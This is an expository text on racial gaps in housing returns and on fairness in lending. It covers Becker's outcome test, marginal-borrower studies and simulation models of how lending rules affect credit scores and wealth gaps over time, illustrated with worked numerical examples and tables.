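A credit score captures only part of how a mortgage turns out for the borrower. The house is often a family's largest asset, and its sale price can matter far more than 75 points on a credit score. Kermani and Wong followed 13.6 million mortgaged home purchases, comparing the price paid with the price at sale (or an estimated value if the owner hadn't sold by 2020). White owners gained an average of 2.8% a year, Hispanic owners 0.6% and Black owners 0.5%. On a $200,000 house held for ten years, the gap between 2.8% and 0.5% is about $53,000.

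In ordinary sales, Black owners' houses had risen in value only 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than white owners' houses, and Hispanic owners did better than white owners. The overall gap came from distressed sales, meaning foreclosures and sales for less than the owner still owed. Black and Hispanic owners were about twice as likely to have one, and lost more when they did. A foreclosed house sold for about 39% below its estimated value if the owner was Black, 40% if Hispanic, and 28% if white.

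Buying in a bad year or a badly hit county explained about a third of the overall gap. Higher credit risk visible in borrowers' records explained about half of the difference in distressed sales. In the article published in 2026, Kermani and Wong write that lenders only imperfectly observe the differences in available cash and income stability.

They also made a simple estimate of how these returns affect housing wealth at retirement. If Black households had bought their first homes at the same rate as white households but kept their own returns, the gap in housing wealth would have narrowed by about 1%. If Black households had earned white households' returns but kept their own purchase rates, it would have narrowed by 37%. In this calculation, equal access to home ownership would barely narrow the gap unless more buyers could keep their homes through a bad year.

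That conclusion is open to dispute. Diamond and Diamond (2024), in *Racial Differences in the Total Rate of Return on Owner-Occupied Housing*, studied a representative sample of homeowners from 1974 to 2021 and found that Black and Hispanic owners earned higher but more volatile returns than white owners. They count the rent an owner saves by living in the house, which is a larger share of the price for Black and Hispanic owners. Kermani and Wong also tried a measure that included rent, and still found that Black owners' returns were 2 percentage points a year lower than white owners'.

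Part of the disagreement may come from the periods studied. Nearly all the purchases in Kermani and Wong's data date from 2000 or later, so the housing bust strongly affects their averages, while Diamond and Diamond cover almost fifty years. Both pairs agree that returns vary more for minority owners. A good average return is little help to a family without savings that loses its house in a bad year. The Center for Responsible Lending, an American consumer group, made a related objection to an early version of the study by Bayer and colleagues. It disputed that higher default rates should cast doubt on home ownership as a way to narrow the racial wealth gap.

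### Do unequal default rates prove unfair decisions?

If Black borrowers default more often, some people conclude that lenders sold them bad loans, and others that lenders were too lenient with them. An average default rate isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right.

The usual starting point is the *outcome test*, from the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a lender is prejudiced against group A and approves its members only if they are exceptionally safe. Group A applicants who barely qualify should then repay more often, and earn the lender more, than those in group B. If the lender cared only about profit, loans to applicants who barely qualify would be equally profitable in both groups.

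The test concerns the last borrowers approved in each group, the *marginal* borrowers, but researchers usually see only the average default rate across all of a group's borrowers. In the four-band example, the inframarginality problem made that average higher for group A even though both groups faced the same cutoff. The average can also hide prejudice. For example, a lender might break even at a repayment probability of 80%, but require at least 85% from group B and at least 90% from group A.

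| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers with a 95% chance of repaying | 10 | 90 |
| Approved borrowers with a 90% chance | 90 | 0 |
| Approved borrowers with an 85% chance | 0 (all refused) | 10 |
| Average default rate | 9.5% | 6% |
| Default rate of marginal borrowers | 10% | 15% |
| Lender's expected profit on a marginal loan | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The lender is turning away people in group A whom it would have approved in group B. The last borrowers it approves in group A default less often than the last it approves in group B, and earn it twice as much. The averages seem to show the lender favouring group A because that group's borrowers default more often overall.

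The foreclosure gaps in the housing bust don't show whether lenders were too strict or too lenient with Black buyers. The gaps are averages over everyone who got a loan, and the recession that caused many of the foreclosures came after lenders had approved the loans.

Comparing people with the same score, as Bakker and colleagues did at 650, comes closer to comparing borrowers at the margin of approval. If a lender used only the score and set its cutoff at 650, its marginal Black borrowers would fall behind on payments more often than its marginal white borrowers. Under prejudice against Black applicants, Becker's test would show the opposite. Bakker and colleagues think unequal access to credit is consistent with lenders responding rationally to differences in repayment. But they add that this doesn't rule out discrimination, and point to many studies that found racial gaps in lending, especially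 where loan officers use their own judgement.

Repayment can also reflect how the lender treated the borrower. If a lender charges group A more, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default, the group's default rate rises and the lender looks lenient toward that group. This objection is weaker for the figures on young adults, because phone and electricity companies charge fairly standard prices, but it is serious for mortgages and other loans whose price varies from person to person.

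### Measuring bias at the margin

To apply Becker's test properly, researchers need to find the marginal borrowers. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021) did this with records from a British high-cost lender. Like the earlier study of £200 loans, it compared lenient and strict loan officers. The marginal borrowers are the people whom a lenient officer approves and a strict one would refuse.

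Suppose two loan officers each see 100 similar immigrant applicants. The strict one approves 60, who earn the lender £9,000, and the lenient one approves 70, who earn it £10,500. The ten extra borrowers brought in £1,500, or £150 each. If the same comparison among applicants born in Britain gives £50 each, the lender has been holding immigrants to a higher standard. This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one does. If the two officers prefer different kinds of people, the difference between their totals doesn't show how much the lender earns from borrowers only the lenient officer would approve.

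Dobbie and colleagues found bias against immigrants and older applicants when they measured the lender's long-run profit. The bias disappeared when they used the short-run measure by which the lender judged its officers, so a study that measured only early defaults would have missed it. The difference between the two results suggests that the officers were doing what the lender rewarded, which didn't count later profits from customers in these groups, rather than acting on dislike.

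A lender can also pass Becker's test when its decisions leave some applicants worse off than equally good ones. In the thin-file example, the lender refused everyone in group A because a loan to any of them would have lost money on average, not because it was prejudiced. Yet half of them had a 90% chance of repaying, and applicants in group B with the same chance got loans.

The test also doesn't measure whether the loan is good for the borrower. Dobbie and colleagues' result means the lender could have earned more by lending to more immigrants and older people. But the earlier study of high-cost British loans, by three of the same economists, found that taking the loan lowered the average first-time applicant's credit score and reduced their bank credit. The lender's bias against immigrants was unfair as a decision, but if those it turned away would have fared the same, being rejected may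 have left some of them better off.

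## What happens when the same lending rule runs for years?

A borrower whose credit score changes this year applies with the new score next year. Liu and colleagues' model ends before that second application. Over several rounds, a rule's effect can grow, shrink or even reverse.

A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying is a little below the borrower's break-even point of 2/3. In the one-round model, a loan to this person is harmful because it lowers their score by 15 points on average. If repaying raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, and the lender refuses anyone who defaulted, then 60% of these borrowers get a second loan, which raises their scores by 41.25 points on average. Averaged over all the original borrowers, the second loan adds 24.75 points, so the average change over two rounds is +9.75 points.

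The reversal happens only if repaying makes someone a safer borrower as well as raising their score. If the chance of repaying stays at 60%, the second loan lowers the score by another 9 points on average, for a total change of −24. Most long-run models assume, on little evidence, that a change in score is a real change in the chance of repaying. In the published results of Liberman and colleagues, expensive British loans lowered borrowers' scores without affecting how well they repaid later.

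Refusals can also lead to more refusals. If being refused makes people less able to repay, a group with a low approval rate this year will have a lower one next year. Much of the difference between the results of long-run models depends on whether they include this effect.

### More loans, but a wider gap

*Fairness Is Not Static*, by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, simulates the lending problem of Liu and colleagues over many rounds, so the same people can apply again after their scores change (described in Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). The simulated bank may set a different cutoff for each group.

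The study compared a bank that maximised its profit with one that did the same while meeting equal opportunity at every step. Neither bank had to equalise approval rates, so the simulation is not direct evidence about that rule.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did. The group then received significantly more loans, but its scores also fell more than the other group's. The gap in scores ended up wider than it did under the profit-maximising bank.

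Srinivasan points out that either bank could be called better for the disadvantaged group, depending on whether one counts loans or credit scores. The loan count is weak evidence on its own because a loan that ends in default counts as much as one the borrower repays. Extra loans below the profit-maximising cutoff are also the most likely to end in default. They may still have helped borrowers in ways a credit score doesn't record, such as by covering an emergency, but the simulation doesn't measure that.

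Later papers often cite the study for a broader claim. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, for example, cites it together with Liu and colleagues to show that rules applied one round at a time can't secure fairness in the long run. The lending simulation's result is narrower. Under its assumptions, equal opportunity led to more credit for the disadvantaged group and a larger gap in scores.

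The simulation also showed that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still fail it over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves 60% of would-be repayers in both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. If a larger share of one group's would-be repayers applied in the first year, that group's approval rate over the two years would be lower.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
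| Would-be repayers, year 1 | 60 | 80 |
| Approved, year 1 | 36 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Would-be repayers, year 2 | 40 | 120 |
| Approved, year 2 | 36 (90%) | 108 (90%) |
| Approved over both years | 72 of 100 (72%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

Group A had more of its good applicants in the year when the lender was strict. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise whenever the groups change at different speeds, and score feedback tends to make them do so.

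*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) used the same kinds of long-run measures in a lending simulation and also found that a fairness rule enforced at every step can widen the gap in credit scores. But lenders that learned to pursue profit alone approved a high share of would-be repayers in the better-off group and a much lower share in the disadvantaged group. A wider gap under a fairness rule therefore doesn't prove that the disadvantaged group would be well served without the rule.

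### When refusals feed on themselves

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) assumes the opposite about loans, that approval always helps. In its model, the lender has a fixed number of loans and gives them to the highest-scoring applicants, all of whom repay. The lender makes no mistakes, so it automatically satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds.

Each round, a group's average score loses a fixed fraction of its value, because people have expenses to cover, and gains in proportion to the group's approval rate:

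$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \beta \times \text{approval rate}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the group's average score in round $t$, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that score lost each round, and $\beta$ is the size of the gain from approvals. In the paper's illustration, the protected group has 100 people, the other group has 200, and there are 50 loans a round. Half of the average score is lost each round ($\alpha = 0.5$), and $\beta$ is 5.

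A tiny initial difference is enough to end almost all lending to group A. If group A's average starts at 1.6 and group B's at 1.7, the lender approves 15.5% of group A and 17.3% of group B in the first round. Group A's smaller gain then lowers its average, which lowers its approval rate in the next round. The lender approves 10.3% of group A in the sixth round, 1.5% in the ninth, and almost nobody in the tenth. Group A's average falls toward zero, while group B's settles at 2.5.

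An equal-approval rule stops this. The lender approves one sixth of each group, so in every round both averages lose half their previous value and gain the same amount. The gap between them therefore halves each round, and both averages settle at about 1.67. At that point the lender can use the same cutoff for everyone and still approve both groups at the same rate, so the rule no longer reduces its accuracy.

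However, the rule doesn't make the population as a whole better off. With 200 people at 2.5 and 100 at zero, the average across everyone is also 1.67. The number of loans is fixed and each adds the same amount, so the rule only changes who benefits, and group B ends up lower than it would have without the rule.

Paaßen and colleagues offer their model as proof that even a perfectly accurate lender can produce lasting inequality in some settings, not as a realistic account of lending. Nobody in the model defaults, so it can't be used to test whether an equal-approval rule leads to too much lending, which is the danger in Liu and colleagues' model.

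*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* does include defaults. It tracks a group's average repayment probability, which changes as follows:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p_+\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p_+).$$

The lender approves a share $p_+$ of the group, and those borrowers have an average repayment probability of $\mu_+$. The factor $\beta$ is slightly below 1 because a default does more harm than a repayment does good. The people the lender refuses move to a low repayment probability, $\nu$. In the paper's examples, $\beta$ is 0.99 and $\nu$ is 0.2.

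Those values make refusal very harmful to the group's average repayment probability. A loan does more for that average than a refusal whenever the applicant's chance of repaying is above 0.2/0.99, or about 20%. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the threshold is 67%. For group A in the four-band example, the formula lowers the average from 55.5% to 33% if the lender approves the top 20%, and to 49% if it approves 70%. Approving 70% therefore looks much better than approving 20%, whereas in the one-round model it was harmful.

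With no fairness rule, the groups can end up with different average repayment probabilities, but only if the lender plans ahead. A lender that considers only the current round uses one cutoff for everybody, and both groups end up with the same average. A lender that also values future profits may accept losses on a group now to raise its repayment later, if it expects to recover them. In one example with 25% interest, a group that starts with an average repayment probability of at least 76% climbs to 97.6%. A group that starts lower ends at 61.7%, because raising its repayment would cost the lender more than it could recover.

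A fairness rule prevents this split. Equal approval rates and equal opportunity, as modeled, both give the group with the lower average a lower cutoff. Since more approvals raise a group's average in the long run, the lower group catches up, and from then on the two groups share a cutoff. With the values above, the proof holds for any interest rate up to 395%, which covers nearly all ordinary lending. But it depends on refusal being as damaging as it is in the model.

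When the researchers ran the model on the 2003 credit scores, the Black group stagnated under the unconstrained lender while the white group improved. Equal opportunity raised both groups. Equal approval rates first lowered the white group's average, but both groups ended up above the white group's starting level. A single cutoff for everyone brought the groups to the same level but left both worse off, presumably because it refused so many people. These results are simulated, as nobody has followed real borrowers under the different rules.

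Convergence also requires the lender to judge both groups equally well. If its estimates are equally noisy for both, the groups still reach the same average, although a lower one. If the estimates are noisier for one group, the paper proves that the two averages never become equal, apart from a few contrived cases. Thin files make this a serious limit in practice.

### How people respond to a decision

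*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups within a single model. At any time, each person in the model is either able to repay or not, and the lender sees only a score that imperfectly indicates this ability. After each decision, a person's ability to repay may change, with a probability that depends on whether the lender approved them.

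Approval may give people money and encouragement that make them more likely to repay in future (the "leg-up" effect), or it may leave them with less reason to stay creditworthy (the "lack of motivation" effect).

Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A can repay a loan. The lender approves 30 of them, along with 10 people who cannot. A fairness rule then raises these numbers to 40 and 20. The table shows how many people can repay in the next round, based on invented probabilities.

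| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Able to repay and stays able: approved, refused | 90%, 70% | 70%, 90% |
| Unable to repay but becomes able: approved, refused | 40%, 20% | 20%, 40% |
| Able to repay next round, without the rule | 53 | 57 |
| Able to repay next round, with the rule | 57 | 53 |

The lender makes the same decisions in both columns, but the additional loans leave the group better off in the left-hand column and worse off by the same amount in the right-hand one.

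Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for groups whose scores are equally informative but whose members respond differently to decisions. If the leg-up effect dominates, equal approval rates and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, neither rule narrows the gap, and either may widen it. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases.

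The results differ when the groups respond alike but their scores don't carry the same information. Suppose that people who can't repay tend to score lower in group A than in group B. With a leg-up effect and enough profit on repaid loans, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Equal approval rates may narrow it, but they may also reverse it, leaving group B behind group A. If the two groups would have ended up equal without a fairness rule, imposing one makes them unequal.

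Score feedback doesn't fit neatly into either effect, because approval helps borrowers who repay and hurts those who default. Zhang and colleagues discuss such mixed cases but find them much less predictable, since slight changes in the scores or in people's responses can reverse the result. Their theorem on narrowing and widening the gap therefore doesn't cover the central mechanism in Liu and colleagues' model.

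The researchers also ran simulations on the 2003 scores, assuming a leg-up effect. Equal approval rates generally led to a more equal result than equal opportunity did, and in some settings equal opportunity widened the gap. The researchers had to assume the probabilities of different responses to lending decisions, which they say can be extremely hard to measure.

If two groups respond very differently to lending decisions, no choice of cutoffs can make their repayment rates equal in the long run. In the model, helping applicants become or remain able to repay, whether they were approved or refused, always raises their group's long-run repayment rate. A lender worried about lasting gaps might therefore achieve more by helping borrowers through a bad month than by adjusting its cutoff.

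### Why the models disagree

Creager (2019) was surprised that models of long-run fairness share so few goals and assumptions, since most have a similar structure. For lending, the assumptions that matter most are about the effects of refusing a loan and when granting one does harm.

| Model | Effect of a refusal | When a loan does harm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one round | None | When the chance of repaying is below 67% | Equal approval rates can lower group A's average |
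| Simulation described by Srinivasan | None | When the borrower defaults | Equal opportunity brings group A more loans and a wider score gap |
| Paaßen and colleagues | The group misses a gain it needs to offset a steady loss | Never | Equal approval rates stop group A from being shut out |
| *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* | The chance of repaying moves to 20% | When the chance of repaying is below about 20% | Fairness rules bring the groups together |
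| Zhang and colleagues | Depends on how people respond | Depends on how people respond | The same rule can narrow or widen the gap |

The models that favour equal approval rates assume that refusal does lasting damage and loans rarely do. The field evidence doesn't support this assumption for consumer credit in general. The British payday loans lowered borrowers' scores, and the St. Louis credit-builder loan didn't raise them on average. The assumption is more plausible for mortgages and business loans, which can build wealth in ways that small cash loans can't, but the evidence on housing returns shows that mortgages can also seriously harm borrowers.

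American credit files don't show group A being shut out of credit either. In Bakker and colleagues' data, early access to credit was nearly equal and the score gap barely changed with age, which fits none of the more dramatic predictions. But these figures describe past lending, so they can't show how an equal-approval rule would have affected the gap.

### When a fairer rule wins later

Lenders usually choose a rule by testing it on past data, where more fairness almost always costs some profit. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether that trade-off survives once the rule has changed the applicants. Their lender picks a rule by minimising

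$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{lender's loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness, from 0 (profit only) to 1 (fairness only). Each weight gives a rule that is optimal on today's data, in the sense that the lender can't improve one goal without giving up some of the other. The researchers then let each rule change borrowers' scores, apply it a second time to the new scores, and compare the results. If a fairer rule is now at least as good on both goals and better on one, the less fair rule was a poor choice for everybody.

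Their main theorem concerns a lender that tries to reduce the higher of the two groups' refusal rates. The argument has three steps:

1. Giving fairness more weight lowers the cutoff for group A and never raises it for group B. The newly approved applicants are just below the lender's break-even point, so approving them costs little.
2. Those who repay get higher scores, which makes them profitable customers in the next round. Those who default can drop below the cutoff, and the lender then refuses them.
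3. The newly approved applicants are no more likely to face refusal in the second round than if the lender had refused them in the first. Without the loan, their scores couldn't have risen, so the lender would have refused them again.

The second step works only if approving someone at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, cheaper for the lender than a refusal would. When the lender counts profits and losses on the loans it makes, the expected gain per applicant is

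$$L\,(p^+ - p^*),$$

where $L$ is the lender's loss-to-profit ratio, $p^*$ is its break-even point, and $p^+$ is the chance that someone who started there will repay the next loan after repaying this one. The gain is positive whenever repaying makes the borrower safer.

A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If it lends to six such applicants, it expects five to repay and one to default, for a profit of zero. If the five who repaid now have a 93% chance of repaying again, the lender can expect their next loans to earn 0.58 times the profit on a repaid loan each, or 2.9 times in total, and it refuses the one who defaulted. If it had refused all six at the start, it would have earned nothing from them in either round.

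The comparison covers only the second round, so it understates what the fairer rule costs the lender. The omission hardly matters for applicants at the break-even point, but it matters for those well below it. Suppose the same lender approves ten people who each have a 70% chance of repaying. It loses 8 on them in the first round. The seven who repay might then have a 90% chance of repaying a second loan, and would bring in 2.8 in the second round. The comparison includes the 2.8 but not the loss of 8, which the lender would recover only if these borrowers kept taking out loans.

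The test on the 2003 scores used 500,000 simulated applicants and 200 different weights on fairness. Without a fairness goal, the cutoff score for Black applicants was about 655. The table shows the smallest weight at which no fairer rule did better, under three assumptions about how much a repayment adds to a score.

| Points added by a repayment | Smallest weight not beaten | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
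|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

In all three settings, ignoring fairness was a mistake by the paper's standard, and a larger one when repayment raised scores more. The score gain from a repaid loan, which has not been measured, therefore matters as much to the lender here as it did to borrowers in the one-round model. If repayment raises the score without making the borrower any less likely to default, the lender's gain disappears.

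The result is much weaker for a rule that makes approval rates equal. Such a rule can raise the cutoff for group B, so the lender gives up good loans there. The result then holds only if the lender gains more on group A than it loses on group B, and only if group A doesn't overtake group B, which would reopen the gap in the other direction. On the 2003 scores, where white applicants were 88% of the total, the loss outweighed the gain, and the lender did best in the second round when it gave no weight to equality.

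A lender that judges itself by accuracy can also score better because its borrowers have become less likely to repay. It counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error, so refusing a person with a 50% chance of repaying is wrong half the time. If it instead approves that person, who defaults and drops to a 20% chance, refusing their next application is wrong only 20% of the time, because the default has made them easier to classify.

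This effect made fairer rules look more accurate in the extreme simulation described earlier, where scores could only fall. But no fairer rule earned the lender more profit on the same loans than the profit-maximising rule did.

The study covers only one round of lending and leaves longer periods to future work. Its case for a modest fairness goal is strongest for applicants near the break-even point whose prospects improve when they repay. The study doesn't show that the advantage would last for years or grow.

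### When a smaller gap is bad news

A fairness measure can also improve because refused applicants stop applying. Suppose 50 applicants in group A would repay and the lender approves 30 of them, or 60%. If 15 of the 20 it wrongly refused don't apply again, the lender approves 30 of the remaining 35, or 86%. The equal-opportunity figure rises even though nobody in the group has received an additional loan.

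*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates repeated lending to applicants in a social network, who drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. With no fairness rule, lending appeared to become fairer over time because disadvantaged applicants were leaving, a form of survivorship bias. Equal approval rates and equal opportunity both reduced the immediate difference in how many people left each group. A rule based on causal fairness, which asks how group membership itself affects the decision, kept the numbers balanced and led to less unfairness in the long run. The data are synthetic, so they can't show how many real applicants would leave, but Palit and colleagues also saw the disadvantaged group stop applying when their simulated lender aimed for equal opportunity.

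Refusals can make the same measure look better even if no one leaves. Valdrighi and colleagues note that if a refusal makes a person less likely to repay, that person may no longer count as wrongly refused the next time. A lender could then appear to treat good applicants better because its earlier refusals had made some of them unlikely to repay.

Lending decisions can improve even as the gap between borrowers widens. In the simulations of *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which include markets with several lenders, the difference between the groups' true positive rates shrank steadily over many rounds of applications. This happened because score feedback made strong and weak applicants easier to tell apart, so lenders identified more of the people who would repay. Equal opportunity improved, but applicants who had defaulted fell further behind.

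## Can a lender aim at equal results instead of equal approvals?

Equal approval rates and equal opportunity both constrain approvals without setting a target for borrowers' results. A lender could instead choose the result it wants and work out which approvals would produce it. Liu and colleagues sketch a rule of this kind, in which the lender maximises group A's average score gain while giving up no more than a set amount of profit.

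### Maximising group A's gain

Under this rule, the lender approves people in group A from the highest score down and stops at an approval rate of

$$\beta = \min\{\beta^*,\ \beta^{\max}\}.$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the rate at the peak of the outcome curve, beyond which more loans would lower the group's average, and $\beta^{\max}$ is the highest rate the lender's budget allows.

In the four-band example, the peak is at a 40% approval rate. To reach it from 20%, the lender must approve the 20 people in group A's third band and lose 0.5 on each, or 10 in total. A lender willing to lose only 4 stops at 28%, where the group's average rises by 10.0 points. Even a lender willing to lose 30 stops at 40%, because the next loans would lower the borrowers' expected scores.

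The table compares this rule with the others for 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B.

| Rule | Approval rate, A and B | Average score change, A and B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 20% and 70% | +9.4 and +37.9 | 345 |
| Equal approval rates | 70% and 70% | −7.1 and +37.9 | 275 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% and 50% | +10.9 and +29.5 | 289 |
| Maximise A's gain, giving up at most 10 | 40% and 70% | +10.9 and +37.9 | 335 |

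Group A gains as much as under equal opportunity, but the lender gives up 10 instead of 56 because it doesn't have to turn away profitable customers in group B. Equal approval rates cost the lender 70 and leave group A worse off.

The rule still widens the gap in average scores between the groups, by 27 points compared with 28.5 under the profit-maximising rule. Group B's scores aren't part of the objective, so the lender treats that group exactly as before. A bigger budget wouldn't help, since group A can gain at most 10.9 points in one round.

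The same objective can also require a lender to lend less. The high-cost lender described earlier, which lost only 0.5 on a default for every 1 it gained on a repayment, approved everybody and lowered group A's average by 25.1 points. If it refused the bottom band, it would give up a profit of 6 per 100 people in group A, but the group's average would rise by 10.9 points instead of falling. Neither equal approval rates nor equal opportunity would require the lender to refuse that band.

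This approach depends on knowing how loans affect scores. Suppose the lender assumes that a repayment adds 75 points when it really adds 37.5. A loan to someone in the third band then lowers their expected score by 18.75 points. The lender would spend its budget of 10 and leave group A's average 3.75 points lower than if it had maximised profit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whether regulators could build on such a rule depends on how accurate the outcome model is. There is little field evidence on how much repaying raises scores.

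### Penalising a gap in wealth

To narrow a gap, a lender has to include both groups in its objective. Palit and colleagues simulate a lender that does this over many rounds, with a population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Each round has four steps:

1. Some people apply for a loan.
2. The lender approves or refuses them without knowing their true risk of default.
3. Borrowers who repay become wealthier by 17% of the loan. Everyone else's wealth stays the same.
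4. The results affect who applies next. The wealthier group applies more often, and each approval briefly raises the number of applications from that person's group.

The lender is a reinforcement-learning program, which tries out decisions and adjusts them to increase its total reward over time. Its reward is its profit minus a penalty for unfairness. In one version, the penalty depends on the gap between men's and women's average wealth. In another, it depends on the gap between the approval rates of creditworthy men and creditworthy women, which equal opportunity requires to be zero. The main version of the program also accounts for how its approvals will change who applies.

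The simulation counts money in thousands of dollars, and women start out 13.2 behind on average. These are the results for the program that anticipates applicants' responses:

| What the lender maximises | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth for each 1 of growth in women's | Profit, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with a penalty for the wealth gap | 46.5 | 1.05 | 4.91 |
| Profit, with a penalty for the opportunity gap | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
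| Profit alone | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.50 |

Aiming for equal opportunity had almost no effect, including on the lender's profit. The simulation gives men and women the same spread of default risk, so a lender can easily approve them at similar rates. The lender soon met the target, and the weight on fairness fell to its minimum within the first 40 of 3,000 episodes (blocks of 200 lending rounds). From then on, the lender was in effect maximising profit.

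Men started out wealthier, so they applied more, and their approvals led men to apply even more. By the end they had applied about 5.8 million times, compared with 1.5 million for women. With equal approval rates, the average man therefore got 318 loans and the average woman 80. About a fifth of women and a quarter of men never got a loan.

A penalty on the wealth gap between men and women gave the lender a reason to correct its approvals each time one group pulled ahead. Meeting the target once wasn't enough, because the gap kept reopening. The corrections also kept applications roughly level between the groups. Men received an average of 174 loans and women 161, and only 1% of each group never got one.

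Over the whole run, this lender approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's. The equal-opportunity lender approved about 65% of each. A regulator comparing approval rates would have found nothing wrong with either lender, although one left a wealth gap more than 20 times as large as the other.

### How much weight the simulation can bear

In this model, defaulting doesn't harm borrowers, so lending can only help them. The results of Liu and colleagues depend on the harm from lending too much, which this model excludes. The model also assumes that men and women are equally risky. The simulation tests what happens when groups apply at different rates, and its results may not hold for groups that repay at different rates.

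Palit and colleagues also build their population from American census data on income rather than from real borrowers. They set each person's wealth according to that person's predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and use the same prediction to decide who counts as creditworthy in the equal-opportunity target. They assume the loan sizes, the default risks and the return on a repaid loan.

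The comparison between the two penalties is also not quite even, because the figures of 46.5 and 4.91 million come from a lender with a fixed weight on fairness, whereas the equal-opportunity lender adjusted its weight as it went along. When the wealth-targeting lender adjusted its weight in the same way, the gap was 71.9 and profit fell to 1.30 million, about a sixth of what a purely profit-seeking lender earned. Aiming for equal wealth therefore cost either a third of the profit or five sixths of it, depending on whether the lender fixed or adjusted the weight.

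Results also varied widely between the ten runs of each experiment. The gap of 71.9 between men's and women's wealth is an average over all the runs, so runs in which women came out ahead offset runs in which men did. The average size of the gap within a run was 252. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response to lending, that average size rose to about 1,200, though the gap stayed under control in some runs.

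The evidence is mixed on whether a lender needs to anticipate how applicants will respond. The program that anticipates responses easily beat its direct counterpart. But Soft Actor-Critic, a different standard program that doesn't model those responses, beat the anticipating program on both gap and profit under the same kind of penalty on wealth, with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million. Palit and colleagues set it aside as a baseline because it settled on much the same cutoff under most of the targets. That is a fair reason not to use it for comparing targets, but it doesn't make this result worse.

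A lender that aims at results can still choose a poor target. Two other versions of the lender tried to raise wealth, one for both groups combined and the other for whichever group was poorer. In both, women overtook men and ended up far ahead, by 1,956 and 3,082 respectively. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good result either. A lender that refused everybody would have kept the gap at 13.2, well below the 46.5 in the table, but nobody would have become wealthier. Under the lender with the fixed penalty, average wealth grew by roughly 750 in each group.

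### Limiting the gap between average scores

In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) use a credit-score model much like that of Liu and colleagues. Their lender must make loans that leave the gap between the groups' average scores below a set limit. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a lender could lose by obeying the limit, across all possible populations.

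In a single round, a lender can lose nearly all its profit when the limit on the gap between groups is close to zero, even if the groups' scores start out almost identical. The four-band example shows why acting on a gap quickly is expensive. If the lender only has to stop the gap from widening, group B can't gain more than group A, which can gain at most 10.9 points. The lender therefore has to cut group B's approval rate from 70% to 17%. With 900 applicants from group B and 100 from group A, the lender's profit falls from 345 to about 113. Group A gains no more than it did under the cheaper rule.

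A lender that can wait has a better option, which Jabbari and Wang call investment. It lends to everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people it loses money on at first. In the example, those are the people in the third band, and ten loans to them lose the lender 5. If seven borrowers repay and each moves up a band, their next loans earn it 1.75. About six of those repay and move up again, and their third loans earn about 4.5, so by the third round the lender has more than recovered its loss.

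The gap narrows because scores have a maximum. Borrowers in both groups climb towards it, and group A catches up once group B can't rise any further. Jabbari and Wang prove that the long-run price of fairness is then low. But one version of the proof requires that the people the lender invests in hardly ever default, and that each repayment cuts their chance of default to a third or less of what it was. Borrowers in the third band default 30% of the time, which is far too often to meet the first condition. Another version drops both conditions but updates each person's score only after many loans. If the score moves one level at a time over 100 rounds, each update takes dozens of loans.

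The lender never lends to people whom a loan would harm, so their scores don't change. In the example, they make up 60% of group A and 10% of group B, so the groups' average scores could remain different no matter how long the lender waited. The theorems therefore guarantee that limiting the gap causes little loss only if the permitted gap is large enough to account for these people.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Investment narrowed the gap and earned more in total than maximising profit in each round, even though the simulation did not meet the condition that each repayment cuts the risk to a third. The simulation used artificial scores and only one lender.

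Averages can also match when the groups are different. If everyone in one group has a score of 650, while half the other group has 500 and half has 800, the averages are equal, but many more people in the second group will struggle to borrow. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore compares the groups' whole score distributions by measuring how far scores would have to move to turn one into the other. It aims for both similar distributions and fairness in each decision, since cutoffs that make today's decisions fair may do nothing to narrow the score gap.

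### Steering towards a chosen long-run state

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) choose the state they want lending to settle into, then search for a single approval policy that leads there.

Suppose there are only two scores, low and high, and that each year 20% of group B's low scorers move up and 10% of its high scorers move down. The share of group B with a high score then settles at two thirds, where equal numbers of people move up and down, whatever the share was at the start. If 10% of group A's low scorers move up each year and 10% of its high scorers move down, its share settles at one half. The lender could make the groups equal in the long run by doubling the rate at which group A's low scorers move up, perhaps by approving more of those who would repay.

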